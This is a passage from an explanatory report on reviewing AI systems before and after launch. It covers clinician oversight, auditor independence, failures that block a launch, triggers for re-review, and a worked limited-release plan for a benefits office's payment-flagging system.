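One review suggests that oversight often ends when a system goes live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the review covered 12 studies of clinical AI and found none that described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after deployment, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing.

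The article doesn't name the review, which remains untraced, so it is unclear how the reviewers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. The article's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" also goes further than its figure, because researchers who write about building a system may not describe what the hospital did later.

Even if the count is correct, it covers only 12 studies. If they were a random sample of projects, a count of zero would be consistent with up to 22% of all projects describing such oversight, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nothing suggests that the sample was random, so the true share could be higher.

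*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* supports the more modest conclusion that hospitals may want to monitor their systems but lack good evidence on how to do so. It calls for research on monitoring in practice, including which measurements should trigger action and how to track over-reliance and loss of skill. A reviewer shouldn't cite the figure of none in 12 as established, but should still ask for the monitoring plan and the name of the clinician who has time to carry it out.

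### How independent is the reviewer?

A reviewer can be independent of the developers but still depend on the organisation that wants to launch the product. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that an internal red team, independent of the product teams, tests products designated as high-risk. For other products, the developers generally carry out the manual tests, and the company reviews the results before launch. This assigns the most independent testers to the products where mistakes could do the most harm, but only if each product is designated correctly.

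The reviewer described in OMB's memo works for the same agency as the development team. The memo also encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a programme's results accept its AI risks. That official understands the work and will have to deal with the consequences, but may have promised savings that depend on the launch. The reviewer's comments are most useful if they stay in the file unedited and the official has to answer each one.

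Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The commitments are voluntary, and an outside auditor isn't necessarily independent. A company that chooses, pays and can dismiss its auditor has some influence over how thorough the audit is. Auditors may also see only the documents that staff show them. Before relying on an audit, a reader should find out who set the questions, whether the auditor could test the system directly, and whether the company could keep the findings secret. An audit of a company's internal controls also can't show whether caseworkers elsewhere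 understand a product built on its model.

A senior caseworker from another city might be a better reviewer for the benefits office than a large audit firm. The caseworker would know how long it takes to check a claim and would gain nothing from the launch. The local city auditor could examine the contract and budget. Neither should report to the manager who expects the system to save money.

### Which failures should block a launch?

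For each failure, the reviewer can ask whether a smaller launch would protect the people in it. If it wouldn't, the failure should block the launch. Suppose a drill shows that payments keep stopping even after someone halts the system. Starting with 20 claimants would put fewer people at risk, but each would face the same risk. But if caseworkers have too little time, a smaller launch can give them enough.

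| Decision | Findings that justify it |
|---|---|
| Block the launch | Serious harm can happen before anyone has a real chance to prevent it |
| | Nobody can halt the system safely, or the stop drill fails |
| | Users don't know what happens if they do nothing |
| | No owner has the power and time to act, or people can't get a mistake corrected |
| | Nobody has established that the use is legal |
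| Allow a limited release | People catch fewer errors than the office requires, but extra checks can make up for it |
| | The error rate is uncertain, and mistakes are quick to find and repair |
| | Only some of the staff have passed the tests, and the others won't use the system yet |
| | Staff have practised the fallback, but only for a short time |
| Launch with follow-up | The remaining faults are minor, and each has an owner and a deadline |

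One failure on a blocking question is enough to stop a launch, however good the other results are. Missing evidence on a blocking question should also count as a failure, because otherwise a team could pass by not running the test. OpenAI similarly treats a model that might have crossed a threshold as if it had.

The rule could be too strict where delay is dangerous. If hospital patients are dying because staff notice their decline too late, an imperfect alarm may be better than none. OMB's impact assessment therefore covers the effects of using the AI and of not using it. The reviewer should compare the system with what happens now, and ask whether the hospital could get most of the benefit without the dangerous part. For example, an alarm can alert a nurse without having the power to change a drug dose.

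A limited release needs a maximum number of cases, an end date and results that would stop it early. Without these, it can become a full launch that nobody approved. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must let people opt in and out when possible, and must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. These conditions help, but "when possible" weakens the protection for benefits claimants, who may have no real choice. A pilot should never be exempt from the conditions that would block a full launch.

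### Which changes require a new review?

An approval covers a particular system in a particular setting. OMB requires agencies to plan reassessments after "significant modifications", including changes in how or where people use a system as well as changes to the software. A modification is significant if it affects the system's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documents would now mislead people. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* gives examples from medicine, including a new version, different input data, new devices, a change in the patients and a redesigned workflow.

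Staff cuts also belong on the list, although people may not think of them as a change to the system. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If the original approval relied on those people, it should lapse when they leave.

The new review can be much smaller than the first. These are the parts that the benefits office would need to repeat:

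| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | A silent trial and the planted-error test |
| The office adds a new group of claimants | A silent trial on their claims, with separate results for that group |
| A caseworker leaves | The workload calculation, and the comprehension test for any replacement |
| The deadline or the screen changes | The comprehension test |
| The payments software changes | The stop drill and the test complaint |
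| The system gains the power to act without approval | The whole review |
| A serious incident occurs | The tests that should have revealed the problem, before anyone restarts the system |

Some changes are too gradual to trigger a new review, so each review also needs an expiry date. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, though it exempts some cases, such as a model whose capabilities haven't materially changed. The benefits office could use the same interval, but it shouldn't exempt unchanged models, because its claimants and staff can still change.

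### The decision for the benefits office

The benefits office should not launch the system in its current form, because most flags would stop a payment without anyone having opened the file. A smaller launch wouldn't be enough on its own, because a flag would still stop a payment even if nobody had opened the file.

The first condition is therefore that a flag lapses unless a caseworker confirms it. The office must also pass the comprehension test, the stop drill and the test complaint before it can launch. Its lawyer must confirm that the use is legal.

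Two weaknesses would remain. The caseworkers failed the planted-error test, and the silent trial did not show whether the system's error rate is within the office's 12% limit. A limited release can address both if the office keeps it small enough.

The office could start with 20 flags a day for eight weeks. One of the five caseworkers would check each flag, someone from another team would check it again, and either could cancel it. One of them would phone the claimant before they confirmed a suspension, so the claimant whose sister lent her €400 could explain the payment before losing any money.

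At a 10% error rate, two of the 20 daily flags would be wrong. If each checker has a 63% chance of cancelling a wrong flag and they judge independently, about 11 people would wrongly lose a payment over the eight weeks, compared with about 30 if there were only one checker. The phone calls should reduce that number further. But two checkers would also cancel more correct flags, about 70 instead of 36 if each wrongly cancels 5%.

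The eight weeks would also produce 800 more flags. With the 200 from the silent trial, the office would have 1,000 cases for estimating the error rate, provided the vendor doesn't change the system in the meantime. If 100 are wrong, the plausible range for the error rate would narrow to about 8% to 12%. The two checkers will miss some errors, so the office should also have a specialist re-examine a random sample.

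The release should stop early if the office confirms five wrongful suspensions in one week, since it would expect only one or two. It should also stop if Moreau and Hahn, the two people who can halt the system, are both unavailable. At the end, caseworkers take a new planted-error test, and the reviewer decides whether the office may process more flags.

The five caseworkers could then check at most 50 flags a day. At the rates from the first test, the office would wrongly stop payments to about two people a day. If it finds that unacceptable, it could limit the system to 25 flags a day and have two caseworkers check each one. That would take the same 600 minutes of checking and reduce the expected number of wrongly stopped payments to about one every three days.
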